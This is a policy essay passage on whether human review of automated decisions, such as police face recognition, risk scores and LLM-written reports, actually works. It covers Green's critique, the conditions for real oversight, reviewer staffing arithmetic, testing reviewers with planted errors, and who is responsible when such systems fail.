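### Rules that apply with or without a reviewer

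The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that better definitions will be enough. Crick summarises Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that the policies often rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide. He also argued that such policies can make a flawed system look acceptable. If people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, even a careful and independent officer may be unable to give blurred face matches the "meaningful" review that a law requires.

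A law can avoid part of this problem by applying its other safeguards whether or not a person is involved. An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget does this for federal agencies. It classes an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, even if a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, arrange suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems.

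Under this approach, the FBI must still test a face search even if it adds an officer who presses "confirm". But an agency can argue that an output was only one of many factors and therefore not a "principal basis", and its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The memorandum also does not cover the state and local police who arrested Williams, Dillon and Richardson.

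## What makes human oversight work, and how can it be tested?

Laws that require human oversight rest on the assumption that people can check automated decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sorted the 41 policies in his review by what they require. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these reliably protects people. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if officials know when to override the software, and in most studies they do not. Under policies that call for meaningful input, the reviewer is usually supposed to understand the tool and not depend on it, but explanations can increase people's trust in wrong answers, and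 automation bias persists after training. In one study that Green cites, police in London judged live face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

Human oversight is difficult partly because of the task itself. An agency often buys software because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch the software's mistakes.

Green also objects that a promise of human review makes a poor tool look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion". Green finds a similar contradiction in the *Loomis* judgment on COMPAS. A court has no reason to use a risk score that is not allowed to change any sentence, since the score can only improve sentences by changing some of them.

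People do sometimes catch errors. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes, and the security staff at Kenwood High School correctly cancelled the gun alert. The evidence is mixed, so an agency should have to show that its own oversight works.

### Justifying a tool before using it

Green would require agencies to assess a tool before adopting it. An agency would first ask whether the proposed use crosses a "red line" by violating basic rights in a way that greater accuracy would not fix. If it does not, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. It could leave decisions that follow fixed rules largely to well-tested, transparent software. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the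 remaining cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the tool only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

The experiments would start in a laboratory with members of the public, who are quick to recruit, and continue with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would publish the results with a monitoring plan, and could not begin using the tool until the public or an elected body approved. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

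An obvious objection is that a small police department cannot afford to run two experiments for every product it buys. A national laboratory could test each product once, but the department would still have to test its own reviewers because, as Green notes, officials' responses to a tool depend on local details.

Testing also takes time. The bail trial in Dane County is close to what Green wants, but its first report appeared in 2020 and the analysis of its interim data in 2024. A supplier may replace a neural network several times in four years. If a tool would free people whom judges jail needlessly, delaying its use means more people are jailed needlessly. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments over general-purpose AI, where acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to harm. Delay would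 be a stronger objection to testing if the tools' benefits were better established. Judges in Dane County made no fewer errors with the tool, so a court that had waited for the result would have lost little.

Public approval is a weaker safeguard than the experiments. A council may approve a surveillance tool because most voters like it, even if its false matches fall mainly on a minority.

*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter on due process, also starts with whether to use a tool at all, but it leaves less room for reviewers. It argues that officials should follow a tool consistently if it makes fewer errors than unaided people and spreads them at least as fairly, and should not use it if it does worse. On this view, asking officials to correct a tool case by case makes no sense. The argument suits software that separates mixed DNA samples, because an official who doubts the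 result has nothing better to go on, but it suits a gun detector less well. In the invented school, five out of six flags were wrong, so nobody should send armed police on a flag alone, but the detector may still be useful if a guard can look at each picture and recognise a crisp packet. The school therefore has to test the detector and the guard together.

### Conditions for a real check

Crick proposes three tests of whether a person's involvement is substantive: controllability, authority and contestability. In a face search, controllability would mean that the reviewer has the information and time she needs and can stop a match from reaching the officers who make arrests. Authority would mean that her police force lets her reject the match and does not punish her for it. Contestability would mean that the suspect can learn that police used face recognition, get reasons and challenge them.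 If any of the three is missing, the reviewer's involvement may only disguise the fact that the software has in effect made the decision.

The table sets out more specific conditions for a face search.

| Condition | Failure it guards against | What an inspector could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | The reviewer accepts a lookalike because she sees the same resemblance as the software | Evidence that would be the same if the suspect had a different face |
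| A judgement recorded before the output appears | She adopts the software's answer as her own | An entry in the file that predates the output |
| Enough time | She approves matches that she has not examined | Minutes spent on each output |
| Training | She reads a match score as a probability of guilt | Results on test cases, rather than attendance at a course |
| Authority to refuse | She approves a match she doubts because refusing causes trouble | Refusals that her superiors let stand |
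| Disclosure to the defence | An error that every official missed goes unchallenged | The full candidate list in the defence's papers |
| Logs | Nobody can tell afterwards whether the review worked | A record from which a stranger could reconstruct the case |

One common assumption is that human operators have the authority to decide. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), includes it in a list of assumptions, many of which it considers too optimistic. Even when operators have formal authority, routine paperwork can undermine it. Allegheny County has required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, an arrangement that Green thinks researchers should evaluate. It may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system easier than overriding it. Asking for brief reasons in both cases would remove that difference.

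A reviewer also needs the right aims. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role. The officer in *R v Gibson* who asked Copilot for a statement that would make a judge weep seems to have lacked only the right intentions, and more time or training in the software's errors would not have fixed that.

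### One face-search lead, from picture to warrant

Suppose a camera films a man breaking into a pharmacy at night. A police force trying to meet these conditions might handle the picture as follows.

1. A technician who is not working on the case measures the blur, the angle of the head and the number of pixels between the eyes. The force has set minimum standards by testing its own software on similar pictures. If the picture falls short, nobody runs a search, and the detective looks for better footage.
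2. The detective writes down what she already knows about the burglar, such as his height or a tattoo on his neck. If a candidate later turns out to have no tattoo, she cannot quietly forget that the burglar had one.
3. An operator runs the search at a fixed threshold and saves the full results, the size of the gallery and the software version. If no photograph passes the threshold, the search ends. The operator may not lower the threshold to get a name.
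4. A trained examiner describes the burglar's face before she sees any candidates. She then compares them in random order, without their scores. If she answers "none of these" or "impossible to tell", the lead ends.
5. Another detective looks for evidence that does not depend on the candidate's face, such as fingerprints on the till, phone records or a timesheet from work. A sound alibi ends the lead. If he finds nothing either way, police may keep investigating, but they may not arrest the man or put his photograph in a line-up.
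6. If police do hold a line-up, an officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect runs it. The file records every answer, including a failure to pick anyone.
7. The warrant application discloses the face search, attaches the picture and the candidate list, and includes any evidence that points away from the suspect. The judge refuses the warrant unless something other than his face connects him to the burglary. If prosecutors charge him, the defence gets the same file.

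This procedure would have ended Robert Dillon's case at the picture check or, at the latest, at the search for independent evidence, but it also lets some guilty people go. In the earlier example with a gallery of one million, 1,000 searches produced about 475 correct matches and 1,000 false ones. Suppose detectives find independent evidence against 60 percent of the correctly matched people and, by coincidence, against 1 percent of the others. Police then arrest 285 culprits and 10 innocent people. About 97 percent of the arrests are right, compared with 32 percent if police had arrested everyone the software matched. But 190 correctly matched culprits remain free unless police find other evidence. For a serious crime, this is a reason to spend more time looking for evidence rather than to accept less of it.

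### How many reviewers does a system need?

If a system produces 400 outputs a day and each needs 10 minutes of review, the reviews take about 67 hours a day. Nine people working 7.5 hours each could do this. If the system runs every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, the force would need to employ about 15 people to cover weekends and holidays. If the force limits each person to four hours of comparing faces a day, because accuracy falls during a long session, it needs 17 people on duty instead of nine.

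An inspector can use the same arithmetic to detect token oversight. Two reviewers working 7.5 hours each have 900 minutes between them, or 2.25 minutes for each of the 400 outputs, so they cannot spend ten minutes on each one. The inspector needs to know only the size of the team and the number of outputs to work this out.

These costs are sometimes affordable. British police search the national custody database about 25,000 times a month, or roughly 820 times a day. Reviewing each search for ten minutes would take about 19 people across the country. Looking for independent evidence takes far longer, but only the leads that survive the earlier checks need it. A force that cannot afford the reviewers can run fewer searches, for example by reserving them for serious crimes.

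### Testing reviewers with planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer's screen has a "reject" button. A police force can find out whether the reviewer rejects the right matches only by giving her some that it already knows to be correct or incorrect.

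To test reviewers of face searches, a police force could photograph volunteers who are not in the gallery and search for them. Every candidate the software returned would be a false match, and a realistic one, because it would come from the gallery used in real cases. A test manager would mix these matches into the reviewers' ordinary work and withdraw them before anyone could act on them. The manager would also include some correct matches, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

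Suppose the reviewers catch all of 50 planted errors. They may still miss some real ones. If their true miss rate is m, the chance that they catch all n planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ, assuming that the errors are equally hard and independent. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The value of m is about 6 percent for 50 errors and about 1 percent for 300. A force therefore has to plant about 300 errors, and its reviewers have to catch them all, before it can claim that they miss no more than one error in 100. If the reviewers miss 15 out of 50, the estimated miss rate is 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 18 to 45 percent.

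Reviewers may look harder when errors are common, so the force should plant only a few at a time. At a rate of one planted error per 100 outputs, a system with 400 outputs a day would get four a day, so planting 300 would take 75 days. Divided among nine reviewers, 300 errors is only about 33 each. Even a reviewer who caught all 33 might have a true miss rate of up to 9 percent, so the test measures the team's miss rate more precisely than any one reviewer's.

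The method also works for language models. A tester can insert a false statement into some summaries and delete an important fact from others, then count how many of each the officers find. But testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. To find other kinds, the force can reinvestigate a random sample of the outputs its reviewers accepted, using fresh evidence. It should also track some rejected outputs to see whether anyone still acted on them. At Kenwood High School, the police came even though reviewers had rejected the system's output, and a test with planted errors would not have revealed that failure.

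### Why an override rate proves little

Override rates are much easier to collect than the results of tests with planted errors, and some official guidance relies on them. According to Green, European and British data protection authorities have warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, a regulator should treat the decisions as solely automated.

But the rate does not show whether reviewers rejected the right outputs. In the earlier example, a judge who reversed recommendations at random looked careful but nearly doubled the number of errors.

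A target for overrides would make this worse, because a reviewer could meet it without improving any decisions. Green also points out that if an agency expects its staff to override a tool often, it should improve the tool or stop using it. The override rate can still serve as a warning. If reviewers used to reject 5 percent of matches and now reject 1 percent, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. The agency can find out which by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

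### Who answers for a failure?

After an accident, people tend to blame whoever was nearest the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the operator's expense. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank and were misled. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

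In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the software had also failed to recognise the woman, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out. *What's my role?* (2024) holds both the driver and Uber responsible, the driver because she failed to watch the road, and Uber because it underestimated how far people relax when a system seems to work and so failed to monitor whether she was paying attention.

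Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit led to a similar argument. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a bad investigation, and the companies behind the software also blamed the officers. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use the system. He adds that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the chief counted. For example, a search that always returns 25 candidates is wrong about at least 24 of them, or 96 percent.

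Green would hold reviewers accountable, but would judge them by whether the tool was fit for use and whether anyone could reasonably have done the review. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* supports this approach, arguing that an effective overseer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A reviewer with two minutes for each face and no other evidence is therefore a poor safeguard, and it would be unfair to blame them. An investigator who knows that a licence-plate search found nothing and leaves it out of a warrant application has no such excuse. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes an extreme case in which an alarm is so much better than its operator that she should always obey it. She then makes no difference to the outcome, so blaming her for a false alarm would be unjust.

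A police force can reduce these disputes by naming in advance who is responsible for each decision. If no one is named, shared responsibility can easily leave no one accountable. One person could be responsible for choosing the software, another for the threshold and the number of reviewers, and the investigator for the warrant application. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls such an arrangement distributed responsibility and stresses that it must be traceable.

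Suppliers also need to share responsibility for oversight. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that an employer may struggle to oversee a hiring tool if the developer of the underlying language model withholds technical information. A police force that buys a report-writing tool built on another company's model has the same difficulty. The force could require in its contract that the supplier disclose known errors and announce every change of model.

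### Uses that no review can make safe

Some uses of software may be wrong even if it is accurate and its reviewers are excellent. Green counts police face recognition among them because it expands surveillance, and argues that better review would only make it harder to oppose. Several American jurisdictions have banned police from using it. But a ban also prevents searches that would identify the right person, and detectives would go back to relying more on witnesses, who make mistakes too. Measuring error rates can't settle whether to accept those drawbacks, because that depends on how much one values being able to walk down a street unidentified.

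*Supervising Automated Decisions* would exclude any prediction of a defendant's future conduct that uses facts other than his own past actions. COMPAS assessments can use whether his parents separated and who his friends are. He had no control over his parents' separation, and could hardly have known that his friendships might lengthen a prison sentence. The chapter concludes that a judge should give such a prediction no weight, rather than slightly less. It applies the same principle to reports written by people, so its objection is to the facts used rather than to software.

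In *A Line in the Sand*, Adler, Antoine and Varshney call for a moratorium on any AI in criminal justice that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. They would still allow uses such as summarising case notes to help someone find housing, after trial runs on realistic data. This boundary is hard to draw because summaries can be reused. If a summary written for a housing application stays in the file and a judge later reads it at a bail hearing, an omission could send somebody to jail. A moratorium also needs a stated condition for ending it, because without one it becomes a ban, which nobody has argued for.

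The practical case for prohibition is strongest when a reviewer has nothing to check the output against before it does harm. A detective can find out where a matched suspect was on the night of a burglary. But if a language model reads a defendant's file and predicts that he will commit a violent crime within two years, a judge can't check that prediction when it is made. Only an audit of many past predictions could show whether the model is reliable, and that would take at least two years. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, every audit describes a version that the court no longer uses. A published points table can stay the same for long enough to test. Until a supplier can keep its model unchanged for that long, a court has good reason to keep the model out of decisions about detention, even if a judge reviews every prediction.
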